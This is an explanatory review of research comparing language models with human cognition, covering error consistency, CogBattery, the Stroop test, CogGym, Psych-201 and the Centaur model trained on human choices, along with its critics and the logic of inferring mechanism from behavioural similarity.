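To measure similarity, researchers treat the list of numbers that a network computes for each item as a position in space. If people find a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, "robin" should lie closer to "bird" than "penguin" does. This method requires access to the network's internal values, and researchers have to choose a layer and a way of measuring distance. Different choices can give different results, and no rule determines which one is psychologically meaningful.

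Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a word's probability given the words before it. In base 2, a word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of one in 1,024 has 10 bits. The surprisal hypothesis is that people take longer to process more surprising words. It predicts many fine differences in how people process sentences, but larger language models, which predict text better, don't necessarily predict reading times better than smaller ones.

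Prompting allows the most direct comparison, because the model and the person give the same kind of answer. But the wording and format of the prompt can change the model's answer, and a model that tends to say yes will look human-like on questions where people also say yes.

Process traces became available when developers trained models to write out their reasoning. A longer trace on a harder puzzle resembles a person's longer response time. But the written reasoning may not be what produced the answer. Shah and colleagues cite work in which researchers could read the answer from a network's activity before the network wrote any reasoning.

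Whether language models seem better or worse than people at telling when they are wrong can depend on how their confidence is measured. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, gave language models French general-knowledge questions with two options and asked how confident they were in each answer. Across 41 models, the chance that a right answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one was 57%, compared with 71% for people. When Hou and colleagues instead used the probability that the model assigned to its chosen option, the figure rose to 76%.

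### Failing the same questions

Two subjects with the same score may have failed entirely different questions. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency to measure this. They compare two subjects on the same items and count how often both are right or both are wrong. Some of this agreement is luck, since two subjects who are usually right will usually agree. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, then

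expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Two subjects who are each 80% correct will both be right on 64% of items and both wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68% by chance. Error consistency, written κ (kappa), is the share of the remaining distance that they cover:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

If the two actually agree on 76% of items, κ is 0.08 ÷ 0.32, or 0.25. A κ of 0 means agreement at the level expected by chance, 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative value means each subject tends to succeed where the other fails.

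The measure works best when the two accuracies are similar. A person who is 95% correct and a machine that is 60% correct can agree on at most 65% of items. They would agree on 59% by chance, so their κ can't exceed 0.15 even if the machine fails every question the person fails. The measure also needs enough errors to compare, which rules out tests that are easy for both.

Geirhos and colleagues used κ to compare people with neural networks that label pictures. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories. On 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, κ between pairs of people averaged 0.33. Between people and ResNet-50, a standard network, it was 0.07. It was the same for CORnet-S, which its designers modelled on the primate visual system and which scored highest on a benchmark of similarity to the brain. AlexNet,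 from 2012, got 0.08. ResNet-50 and CORnet-S have quite different designs, but κ between them was 0.71.

More accurate networks did not make more human-like errors on these pictures or on line drawings. They did on silhouettes, but on ordinary photographs their errors were less human-like. Small samples also limit conclusions about individual networks. With 160 pictures, the number of line drawings each subject saw, two subjects who are each 80% correct and whose errors are unrelated could easily get a κ anywhere between −0.15 and 0.15. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) calculated confidence intervals for a later and larger comparison by Geirhos's group. People still agreed with one another more than any network agreed with them, but the networks' intervals overlapped, so the ranking of the networks was not reliable.

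A high κ does not show that two subjects use the same method, since different methods can give identical answers. A κ near zero is better evidence that their methods differ, if the errors come from the method and not from lapses of concentration, which would be unrelated even between two people who think alike. People's agreement with one another shows that a good part of their errors is systematic.

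### Thirteen laboratory tasks

Hou and colleagues tested whether models that show a well-known human effect also make human errors. They wrote text versions of 13 psychology tasks and gave them to 54 open-weight models (models anyone can download) with between 0.36 billion and 141 billion weights. The human data came from earlier studies and were mostly records of individual participants.

In the 2-back version of the n-back memory test, some letters are lures, which appeared recently but not two steps earlier. Both people and the models said "match" to lures more often than to other non-matching letters. A researcher who checked only for this effect would have called the models human-like and missed two differences. The models said "match" to 33% of the ordinary non-matching letters, compared with 7% for people. They also said "match" to real matches only 5 percentage points more often than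 to lures, compared with 37 points for people.

Other tasks produced differences in both directions:

| Task | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat nine digits in order | 33% | 75% |
| Repeat three digits backwards | 96% | 61% |
| Name a colour when the word says another colour | 93% | 56% |
| Wrongly "remember" a word related to those on a list | 77% | 45% |
| Words recalled after one reading of a 16-word list | 7.2 | 13.5 |
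| Say what a character with a false belief thinks | 98% | 77% |

Some of these gaps come from adapting the tests to text. The digits and the word list stayed in the model's context, so repeating them was closer to copying than to remembering. No person took the text versions, and Hou and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can't separate the effect of the new format from the difference between people and machines.

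A model may also misunderstand a task, as Hu and Lewis found with n-back. Hou and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only models that did better than chance. Among the 32 models that passed on 2-back, the excess of false matches was as large as before. But the filter was weak, since 19 of the 32 were less than 60% accurate when matching and non-matching letters counted equally.

Betting produced the least human-like behaviour. The models classified strings of letters and then bet one or two sweets on each answer. Thirty-seven of the 54 always made the same bet, including Gemma 3 27B, which classified 87% of the strings correctly but always bet low. Hou and colleagues then labelled the bets A and B and tested the models again with the labels both ways round. Of the 51 models retested, 30 chose the same letter at least 90% of the time, whichever bet it stood for. Most of the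 constant betting therefore came from a preference for a label and had little to do with confidence.

Psychologists would group these 13 tasks under five headings, such as working memory and metacognition. Hou and colleagues tested whether the headings help to predict the scores of an unfamiliar family of models. They predicted each task score from the model's general level on the other 12 tasks, then added its average on the other tasks under the same heading. Adding this average reduced the prediction error by 3%, which was within the margin of uncertainty. They also tried all 600,600 ways of sorting the tasks into five groups of the same sizes as the original ones, and 15% of these predicted the scores at least as well.

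In simulations by Hou and colleagues, the test usually favoured the headings when they mattered as much in models as they seem to in people. This supports a doubt about ability profiles, because a heading such as "working memory" shows where a task came from, but a model's score on one such task may reveal little about its score on another. The result covers only 13 text-based tasks, and Hou and colleagues do not claim that the headings are no better than random.

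### The Stroop test on longer lists

A model's errors may look human on a short test but not on a longer one. In the Stroop test, which dates from the 1930s, people name the ink colour of printed colour words. They are slower and make more mistakes when the word and ink don't match, such as "red" in blue ink, because they have to suppress the habit of reading. Suketu Patel, Hongbin Wang and Jin Fan published a version for language models in June 2026. They showed images of one to 40 words to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were leading models at the time of the main tests.

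On short lists in the Stroop test, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did somewhat worse when words and colours conflicted, as people do, but the models' accuracy fell sharply on longer lists. TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test* reports that GPT-4o named 91% of the conflicting colours correctly with five words, 57% with ten, 22% with 20 and 15% with 40. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 76% right with 20 words but 24% with 40. People maintain around 95% accuracy in tests that last up to an hour. The PNAS Nexus press release *AI fails classic attention test* reports that on lists mixing matching and conflicting words, accuracy on the conflicting ones dropped to almost zero.

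In one control condition, the models read the words almost perfectly, so they could see the list. In another, they named the colours of strings of Xs almost perfectly, as Patel told Dolan (2026) in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*. They had trouble naming colours only when there was a word to read. In one conversation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet received an image of ten words without instructions, identified it as a Stroop test, and then named only seven of the ten colours correctly.

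Patel and colleagues attribute the collapse to the design of language models, which weigh parts of their input against each other but have no separate mechanism for holding on to a goal and blocking a competing habit. In September 2025 they tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a smaller sample and found only slight improvements. GPT-5 made no mistakes when it wrote and ran a program to identify the colours, but Patel regards this as avoiding the test, like a person who blurs their vision to avoid reading. That objection is fair if the test is meant to measure the network's control over its habits rather than what the whole product can do.

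Five models are a small sample for a claim about a whole class of designs, and all five now have successors. Patel accepts that more training could make models reliable on longer lists, but thinks they would be learning a skill specific to the task. Hou and colleagues' text version of the Stroop test offers some evidence that larger models come closer to people. Conflict between word and colour raised the error rate by 37 percentage points for the average model and by five for people, a gap of 32 points. For the nine largest models without built-in reasoning, the gap was about four points. The test presented colours as text labels, so it doesn't show how larger models would do with 40 words in an image.

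### Common sense in 258 experiments

The tasks in these studies mostly have right answers, but *CogGym* concentrates on everyday judgements that often don't, such as how much blame each of several people deserves for an accident. Its team converted 258 experiments from 100 papers into a standard format, from which a program generates a web page for human participants and a matching prompt for a model. The team then put each question ten times to each of 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026.

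The main score is R², the squared correlation between people's average answers and the model's. For ratings, each question contributes one pair of averages. For multiple-choice questions, each option contributes the share of people who chose it and the share of the model's ten runs that did. R² runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the model's answers rise and fall with people's, so it can be 1 even when the answers differ. For example, R² is 1 if people's average ratings of three actions are 20, 40 and 60 and the model's are 50, 60 and 70.

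People's answers vary, so even a perfect model of people would not reach 1. To estimate how well it could do, the team repeatedly split the human participants into two halves, compared them, and adjusted for the halves' smaller size.

| Material | Best model (R²) | Agreement between groups of people (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

The team also compared the whole spread of answers. A model's ten runs were nearly identical, so they asked each model to state how people's answers would be distributed. The best score on text was 0.10, where 0 is a perfect match, compared with 0.05 between groups of people. This score measures how well a model can describe people's disagreements, not whether its own answers vary as much as people's do.

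Low agreement could also come from unreliable human data or from faults in the conversion. In a replication of 15 randomly chosen experiments, the averages of 521 new participants matched the original ones with an R² of 0.84, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.62 on the same experiments. Most of the gap between the model and people therefore seems to be real.

In the 11 experiments that reported accuracy, the models' answers that differed from people's were more often mistakes than signs of better reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 73% of the time and people 79%, a difference that could be chance. The better Gemini did relative to people, the more closely its answers followed theirs, with a correlation of 0.72. With only 11 experiments, that correlation is very uncertain (from 0.19 to 0.93), but a positive one is plausible because the tasks involve everyday judgements, which people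 are good at.

Contamination was harder to rule out. Given the materials but no internet access, Gemini 3.1 Pro named the exact title of 29 of the 175 source papers. Its answers were not significantly closer to people's when it guessed the title more accurately. However, a model could still have learned a paper's findings without being able to produce its title.

### Predicting each response

The third large comparison tested how well models predict people's responses, instead of asking the models for their own answers. For *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from 208,021 participants who made nearly 26 million responses in hundreds of experiments. Each transcript contains the instructions, everything the participant saw and everything they did. In one, the participant is told to press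 E if a word exists in English and R if it doesn't, and wrongly presses R for "seaplane". The model reads the transcript up to each response and assigns a probability to what the participant did next. To do well, it has to give some probability to mistakes like this one.

The score is the average negative log-likelihood of people's actual responses, which is their average surprisal measured with natural logarithms. Lower scores are better. The best model, the base version of Qwen2.5 72B from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 1.557, which means it typically gave a probability of 21% to the response that the person gave. A probability this far below 100% can still be a good prediction when a response has many possible values.

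Binz and colleagues compared base models from three open families, Qwen, Llama and Olmo, with their post-trained versions. The base model predicted people better in almost every pair, but the differences were small. They were measured with Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages in units of standard deviation, where 0.2 is conventionally small. The average difference was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for models trained to reason at length and 0.07 for models extended to handle images. The differences were largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Putting the transcript in the chat format normally used with assistants made their predictions worse, so the published comparison leaves that format out and uses the setting that suits them best.

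One explanation is that post-training makes a model overconfident. Suppose people choose option A 70% of the time. A model that gives A a probability of 70% scores 0.61, while one that gives A 99% scores a worse 1.39, because it leaves a probability of only 1% for the other choices. Both models rate A as the likelier choice, so they would be equally accurate if researchers only counted correct guesses. Binz and colleagues counted correct guesses on the experiments with fixed options, and the assistants still did worse, so overconfidence can't be the whole explanation.

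They suggest that post-training replaces human habits with correct answers, because developers reward models for being right and useful. Further training need not have this effect. Centaur, which Binz's group fine-tuned on people's choices, predicted behaviour better than it did before fine-tuning, even on tasks outside its training (*d* = 0.28).

Many researchers try to make assistants more human-like by describing the person they should imitate. Binz and colleagues placed a short interview before each transcript, giving the participant's age, gender, nationality, education and, where available, diagnoses and questionnaire answers. The added information changed the predictions by between −0.02 and 0.02 in *d*, which is practically nothing, even in studies of children and adolescents, where age is known to affect behaviour. Such descriptions may still help a model imitate the average of a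 group.

### Are newer and larger models more like people?

The three comparisons seem to give different answers to this question.

| | CogBattery | CogGym | Psych-201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 54 open models | 50 open and commercial models | Open base models and the versions made from them |
| Tasks | 13 laboratory tasks, mostly with right answers | 258 experiments on common sense, often without right answers | Hundreds of experiments, including gambles, learning and language |
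| Evidence from the model | Its answers | Its answers over ten runs | Probability of each person's next response |
| Measure | Distance from the human average in each condition | Correlation with people's average answers | Average negative log-likelihood |
| Finding | Larger models not consistently closer | Larger and newer models closer | Newer base models closer, but post-training costs more |

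The results of Psych-201 and CogGym are compatible because they make different comparisons. CogGym ranks assistants such as Gemini and Claude against one another, while Psych-201 compares each assistant with its own base model. In the Qwen family, the loss in predictive accuracy from instruction training grew from a *d* of 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, while the base models improved. For example, if an old base model scored 1.70 and its assistant 1.72, and a new base model scored 1.60 and its assistant 1.66 (lower is better), the new assistant would predict people better than the old one, even though post-training worsened its score by three times as much.

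Larger models tend to be newer, so CogGym statistically separated the effects of size and release date for the open models. Size was associated with a closer match to people on text, images and video. After controlling for size, newer models showed no significant improvement on text or images and only a small one on video.

CogBattery and CogGym differ mainly in their tasks. A more capable model gets closer to people on tasks they do well, such as judging what a speaker meant, but can move past them on tasks where they make mistakes that a machine need not make. In a CogBattery task that requires responding to one colour and holding back for another, people wrongly responded 21% of the time, while the nine largest models without built-in reasoning never did. Larger models generally did better on the CogBattery tasks, with a correlation of 0.80 between a model's overall level and the logarithm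 of its size, but better scores moved them closer to people on some tasks and further away on others.

Some of CogGym's trend may also come from how models are questioned. Hu and Frank found that asking models questions directly, instead of reading their probabilities, lowers the scores of smaller models more. A small model may therefore have learned more about human judgements than its written answers show, and part of the apparent gain from size may be a gain in following instructions. Researchers could measure that part by running base models and assistants of several sizes on the same CogGym experiments and scoring both their probabilities and their answers.

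## Can an AI system trained on human behaviour serve as a model of the mind?

Most of the models in the previous section learned from general text and from developers' ideas of a good answer. Researchers can also train a model on records of what people did in experiments, so that it predicts their behaviour as well as possible. The best-known model of this kind is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*.

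Binz and colleagues started from Newell's complaint that psychology had many small theories and no account of how they fit together. Prospect theory, for instance, predicts how people choose between gambles but not how they learn or plan. They regard a single model that predicts behaviour in any experiment as a step towards a unified theory, and they leave the theory itself for later work. According to Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, their first draft went further and presented Centaur as the first true unified model of human cognition.

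### Training on ten million choices

Binz and colleagues first built Psych-101, the smaller predecessor of Psych-201. Psych-101 contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants in 160 experiments, mostly on learning and decision-making. The researchers transcribed each experiment into ordinary text by hand.

They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta with 70 billion weights. They kept those weights fixed and added small tables of new numbers, called adapters, to each layer of the network. A layer's calculation becomes

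output = XW + αXL₁L₂

where X is the input, W is the table of fixed weights, L₁ and L₂ are the new tables, and α sets how much the new tables count. If W has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it holds 64 million numbers. L₁ then has 8,000 rows and 8 columns, and L₂ has 8 rows and 8,000 columns, so together they hold only 128,000. Across the whole network, the new numbers amount to 0.15% of Llama's weights. Training took about five days on one graphics processor. It adjusted the new numbers only to make people's recorded responses more probable, so Centaur did not learn to predict the instructions or the stimuli.

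### New participants and new experiments

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. They compared it with Llama before fine-tuning and with 14 specialised cognitive and statistical models, including prospect theory and learning models like the one Hayes and colleagues fitted to slot machine choices. The score is the average negative log-likelihood of people's responses, as in the Psych-201 comparison, so lower is better. Random guessing scores 0.69 with two options and 1.10 with three.

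| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three uncertain options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

On the first test, Centaur typically gave a 64% probability to what a person did, compared with 57% for the specialised models, and it beat them in all but one experiment. Versions of Llama that other developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions or to reason did no better than plain Llama, so the improvement came from the human data rather than from fine-tuning in general.

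The specialised models had some disadvantages in this comparison. Binz and colleagues gave each of them one set of parameters for all participants, whereas researchers usually fit such models to each person, as *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out. Centaur could pick up an individual's habits from earlier in the transcript. When Binz and colleagues made Centaur predict each response in two experiments without seeing the earlier ones, its advantage over the specialised models disappeared. For the three-option task, they took the specialised model's parameters from a two-option version, so its score of 0.98 shows that those parameters transferred badly, not that psychologists can't model the task.

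### Predicting a person and imitating one

In these tests, Centaur's input always included the real participant's previous responses. A stricter test is to have it complete an experiment alone, with its own choices added to the transcript. Binz and colleagues tried this on the horizon task, in which people choose between two options with uncertain payoffs and have either one or six choices left. Centaur averaged 54.1 points and people 52.8, and a fitted parameter for information seeking was similar for both.

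The next test of Centaur was the two-step task. A player chooses one of two spaceships, each of which usually flies to its own planet but sometimes goes to the other, and then picks an alien who may hand over treasure. Sometimes a player takes the first ship, lands unexpectedly on the second ship's planet and finds treasure there. A player who repeats rewarded choices will then take the first ship again, while one who considers where each ship usually flies will switch to the second. Some people use the first strategy, some the second, and some a mixture, and Centaur's simulated players showed the same range.

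Namazova and colleagues got results less favourable to Centaur from three tasks. In one, the first option gives a reward 80% of the time and the second 20%, and these odds swap after 50 rounds. Centaur predicted choices in this task better than Llama did, but when it played alone it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it kept choosing the first option to the end. Llama's own play was closer to the target behaviour, which came from a simulated learner rather than people. On the horizon task, which used human data, Centaur's simulated choices did not show the usual difference between having one choice left and having six. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding on the same task. The two research teams measured exploration differently, one with a fitted parameter and the other with the share of best choices in each round, and an average score can hide differences in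 how players reached it.

The third task was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in Psych-101. People sort cards by an unstated rule, such as colour or shape, and must notice when it changes. A specialised model was better than Centaur at both predicting and imitating people. Centaur made the two usual kinds of error, sticking to the old rule and losing track of the right one, more often than people did.

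Sohail and colleagues' fitted models had shown the same gap between predicting a player and imitating one, and it can be very large. A player who picks the first option for 55 rounds and the second for the next 45 repeats their previous choice 98 times out of 99. A rule that always predicts a repeat is therefore almost always right, but it would never switch if it were used to generate choices.

### Brain scans

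Binz and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning on choices had made Centaur's internal activity more like brain activity. They used scans of 94 people who each made 300 choices in the two-step task. For each person and brain region, they fitted an equation that predicts the region's activity from the numbers inside the network, then tested it on scans they had held back. Centaur's internal activity gave better predictions than Llama's at every layer they examined, and a conventional cognitive model did much worse.

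The predictions were most accurate for the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand, and participants pressed the buttons with that hand. Binz and colleagues accept that Centaur's ability to predict choices may explain this result. Centaur also did better than Llama in regions associated with reward, a result that button presses explain less easily. In a second dataset, where five people read 1,000 sentences, the gain from fine-tuning was barely significant overall and not significant at any single layer.

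### Taking away the instructions

In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested whether Centaur uses the description of a task at all. They took the four tasks on which it had done best and altered the text in three ways. One version had no instructions, another began with a false instruction to answer J every time, and the third contained only the letters of the participant's past choices.

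Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks without instructions or with the false instruction, and on two tasks with only the list of letters. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues, such as a participant's tendency to repeat or alternate answers. They also report that Centaur did significantly better with the original text than with any altered version, so it was using some of what they had removed.

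The result with the false instruction is weaker evidence than it looks. Binz and colleagues trained Centaur to predict the person in the transcript, who never saw Liu and Ding's instruction. The transcript shows that person pressing both keys, contrary to the instruction. A good predictor should expect them to keep using both, and a human reader probably would too. The result with the list of letters is harder to dismiss, because nothing in the list identifies the task. It shows that past choices alone can predict people better than some respected cognitive models do.

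Binz's group did not respond to Live Science's questions for its article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither study, told the site that four tasks do not refute the broader programme but are enough to shift the burden of proof.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a broader version of the test. They fine-tuned smaller language models on Psych-101, then removed information from the transcripts of 27 experiments. Their new condition kept the sentences but blanked out the details, so that "a big black square" became "a shape" and a number of points became "some points". They measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing survived:

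| What the transcript still contains | Advantage over guessing |
|---|---|
| Everything | 100% |
| Everything except the instructions | 84% |
| Past choices and sentences with the details blanked out | −12% |
| Past choices and a minimal list of possible answers | −26% |

A negative figure means the model did worse than guessing. Liu and Ding's finding about missing instructions held up, since removing the instructions reduced performance only slightly. But these models depended heavily on what participants saw and what feedback they got, which a model relying on habits alone would not.

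These models were smaller relatives of Centaur, with at most 14 billion weights, so the result is only indirect evidence about Centaur. The altered transcripts were also unlike anything in the training data, and a model may fail on them for that reason alone. To find out how much can be learned from past choices, researchers would have to train a model only on those choices.

### A model without a theory

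Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues make a more basic objection in *Centaur: A model without a theory*. They argue that Centaur lacks the most elementary limits of the human mind and behaves implausibly when an experimenter changes a task slightly or gives absurd instructions. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. The difference in memory is unsurprising, since a language model can copy a list from its input, as in Hou and colleagues' digit test, but a theory of human memory has to explain why people forget.

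Binz and colleagues tested whether Centaur could predict reaction times. People take longer when they are less certain what to choose, so the researchers used the spread of Centaur's predicted choices to predict nearly four million response times. This accounted for 87% of the variation, compared with 75% for Llama and 77% for the cognitive models. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, object that the spread adds no information beyond the predicted choices, so a model that fits choices well should pass this test too. Centaur does not specify how long any mental step takes, unlike ACT-R, which uses cycles of 50 milliseconds.

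Orr and colleagues, who include developers of ACT-R and similar architectures, object that Centaur could have learned almost any pattern of behaviour, and that a theory that rules nothing out does not explain why people behave as they do. No serious theory of memory allows memories to become easier to retrieve as time passes, or longer lists to be easier to remember than short ones. If the human data had shown either pattern, Centaur would probably have learned it from the same training.

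Binz and colleagues gave Centaur a study in which participants had to predict the moves of either people or an artificial player. Centaur was right about people 64% of the time and about the artificial player 35% of the time, much like the human participants. This suggests that the finished model does not fit all behaviour, but Orr and colleagues' objection is that the training method could produce a model to fit any behaviour. Testing that would mean training a second model on invented, inhuman data. If that model succeeded as well as Centaur, the good fit to people would not be due to a resemblance between the network and the mind.

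Orr and colleagues also dispute that Centaur is general, because although it performs 160 experiments, the network does only one task, predicting the next token of a text. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) makes a similar argument formally, representing an experiment as a series of steps in which the model takes in the text so far and adds to it. This argument is less convincing, since one could describe a person in a laboratory just as abstractly, as turning sights and sounds into finger movements. More importantly, no participant took the text versions of the experiments. Psych-101 pairs a written description with responses that people often gave to pictures under time pressure, and nobody knows how differently they would have responded to the text.

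### Can other models do as well?

Da Pelo and colleagues tried to match Centaur on the two-step task using language models that had not been fine-tuned on human choices. They gave five models a document about the task's rewards, and the software looked up information in it before each answer. The best system, using Llama 4 Maverick, scored 0.54, where lower is better, and the others, including GPT-5.1, scored between 0.55 and 0.58. Centaur's published score is 0.51 and the specialised model's is 0.61. They conclude that a system can fit human choices well without being cognitively plausible.

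The comparison is loose, as the paper acknowledges, because it covers only 300 decisions and estimates probabilities by asking each question 150 times and counting the answers. The paper's own control experiment raises a bigger problem. Removing information about the current round's reward from the document worsened the scores of the two retested systems to 0.67 and 0.69, about the level of guessing. The systems had apparently done well by using this information, which participants learn only after choosing. Their results therefore don't show that ordinary language models can replace Centaur, but they do show that a system can get a respectable score in a way no participant could.

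Their brain analysis has a similar weakness. They gave the models an example of typical activity in 14 brain regions and asked them to produce values for the same regions for each decision. Because some regions are usually more active than others, a model could score well by repeating roughly the same profile. Binz and colleagues had set the harder task of predicting how activity within one region changes from moment to moment.

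Da Pelo and colleagues also rate Centaur's cognitive plausibility at 0.42 out of 1. Centaur scores well on matching human performance but lacks three of the four mechanisms they consider necessary, including a limited working memory. Half the rating depends on those mechanisms, which they took from the standard theory of how people learn from reward. The rating therefore measures agreement with that theory, and would be misleading if the theory were wrong.

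### Finding what a theory misses

A model can be useful to science without explaining anything. Namazova and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins without simulating how they fold. Psychologists can use a good predictor of behaviour to find where their own theories fall short.

Binz and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people chose between two products using ratings from four experts of differing reliability. They asked the language model DeepSeek-R1 to explain the participants' choices. It suggested that people choose the product with more positive ratings and, in a tie, follow the most reliable expert. Binz and colleagues turned this into an equation, which fitted people's choices better than the three strategies from the original study but worse than Centaur. The equation scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5 on a measure of fit that penalises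 extra parameters, where lower is better.

They then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the equation predicted badly, a technique called scientific regret minimisation. In all of them, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. One such choice looked like this:

| Expert (reliability) | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
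| 1 (90%) | Positive | Negative |
| 2 (80%) | Negative | Positive |
| 3 (70%) | Negative | Positive |
| 4 (60%) | Positive | Positive |

Counting ratings favours B by three to two, but the participant chose A. Binz and colleagues replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of two strategies. One counts every rating equally, and the other gives the experts weights of 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛, so that A scores 1.125 and B 0.875. The average favours A if the second strategy has more than 80% of the weight. The new equation is readable and scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur.

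Binz and colleagues found the better rule themselves, by using Centaur to identify which choices were predictable and then working out why. The technique normally needs a very large dataset from the experiment being studied, but this experiment had fewer than 100 participants. However, they improved and scored the equation on choices from the same study, so it still needs to be tested on new people.

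The gap in accuracy between a predictor and a theory also needs interpretation. If Centaur predicts better because it uses a participant's tendency to alternate between two keys, a theory of how people weigh evidence does not need to match its accuracy.

GeCCo, a system from Milena Rmus and colleagues, avoids the opaque model by having a language model write cognitive models as computer programs, without any fine-tuning. According to Oh and Gobet, these programs predicted people's behaviour as well as or better than Centaur and the best hand-written models. Such programs express hypotheses that researchers can read, criticise and test in new experiments, unlike 100 million adapter parameters.

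### How large does the model have to be?

Oh and Gobet trained fourteen models with between 135 million and 14 billion weights to test whether a predictor needs to be as large as Centaur. Size made little difference on new participants in the Psych-101 experiments. Centaur scored 0.524 in their reproduction. This is an average over 38 tasks and is not comparable with the 0.44 above. Models with 8 billion weights and adapters the same size as Centaur's scored 0.517. With larger adapters, a model with 0.6 billion weights, less than 1% of Centaur's size, matched Centaur.

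Larger models did much better on 18 experiments from Psych-201 that were not in the training data. The eight models compared most closely scored between 0.788 and 1.033 on these experiments, but between 0.509 and 0.537 on the familiar ones. Only three of the fourteen fine-tuned models beat the best model without fine-tuning, which had 14 billion weights. The small models had learned a lot from Psych-101 about its own kinds of experiment and much less about others.

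Oh and Gobet therefore recommend the small models for one purpose, which is to estimate the noise ceiling. This is the best score any theory could reach given how variable people are. If people choose A 70% of the time and nothing predicts when, no theory can score below 0.61. A theory that scores 0.65 in such an experiment leaves little to explain, but the same score would be poor in an experiment where a trained model reaches 0.40. The trained model's score may not be the ceiling either, since a better model might score lower still.

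### A reference for human behaviour

The same models could help people who evaluate AI systems. For example, a company could test whether its assistant takes risks as its customers would by giving it a set of gambles and comparing its choices with a trained model's predictions of what people would choose. If the model predicts that people would choose the safe option 70% of the time and the assistant always chooses it, the assistant is more cautious than people are. The company could check thousands of gambles this way before paying anyone to take part in a study.

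This works best for experiments close to those in the training data. Psych-101 contains many choices between gambles, but for an unusual test the company would still have to recruit people, because the model's predictions could be badly wrong without any sign of it. Given what Namazova and colleagues found, the company should also use the model to predict single choices rather than to simulate a person for a whole session. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that their participants come mostly from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries, so customers elsewhere may take different risks.

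## Does matching human behaviour show that a machine thinks as people do?

Even if a successor to Centaur predicted people's choices as well as anyone could in every experiment, and also behaved like a person when it played alone, we could still ask whether it reached its answers as people do. Here that means following roughly the same steps, which is the middle of Marr's three levels. Requiring the process to be identical would be too strict. Da Pelo and colleagues recall a remark by Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener that the best model of a cat is another cat, preferably the same one.

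### Two clocks with the same face

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, examine how researchers argue from neural networks to the brain. Much of the published reasoning, in their analysis, amounts to this:

- If a model's results correlate with people's behaviour or brain scans, the model does what people do.
- This model's results correlate with them.
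- Therefore, this model does what people do.

The conclusion follows from the two claims above it, but Guest and Martin doubt that anyone really believes the first claim about something as complex as the brain. Researchers have better reason to believe the converse, that if a model does what people do, its results will correlate with theirs. But with only the converse, inferring the mechanism from the correlation is a mistake, which logicians call affirming the consequent. If it rained overnight, the street is wet, but a wet street doesn't prove that it rained, because someone may have washed it.

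Guest and Martin illustrate the problem with two clocks that have identical faces, one run by cogs and the other by a microchip. Both tell the time, but taking the digital one apart would teach you nothing about how the cogs turn the other's hands. Very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, which philosophers call multiple realizability.

Some language models trained to predict the next word also predict brain activity during language use well. *Computational Language Modeling and the Promise of In Silico Experimentation* warns that the brain may not work by predicting the next word, despite this match.

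Researchers can also wrongly conclude that the brain lacks something because a model works without it. When people listen to a stream of four-word sentences at four words a second, their brain activity has rhythms at the rates of the words, the two-word phrases and the sentences. Stefan Frank and Jinbiao Yang reproduced these rhythms using word vectors, lists of numbers that capture which words occur in similar contexts but not sentence structure. *Inferring the nature of linguistic computations in the brain* reports that others took this as evidence that the brain doesn't build sentence structure. The result shows only that the rhythms don't prove that the brain builds it.

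Guest and Martin add that researchers treat failures differently from successes. If correlation showed sameness, a network that matches people on ordinary photographs should not be fooled by the faint changes that Firestone discussed. When such a network is fooled, researchers tend to conclude that it needs more training or a better design. Millière and Rathkopf complained that people who judge AI abilities tend to do the opposite, doubting successes and taking failures at face value.

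### How much a match should change our minds

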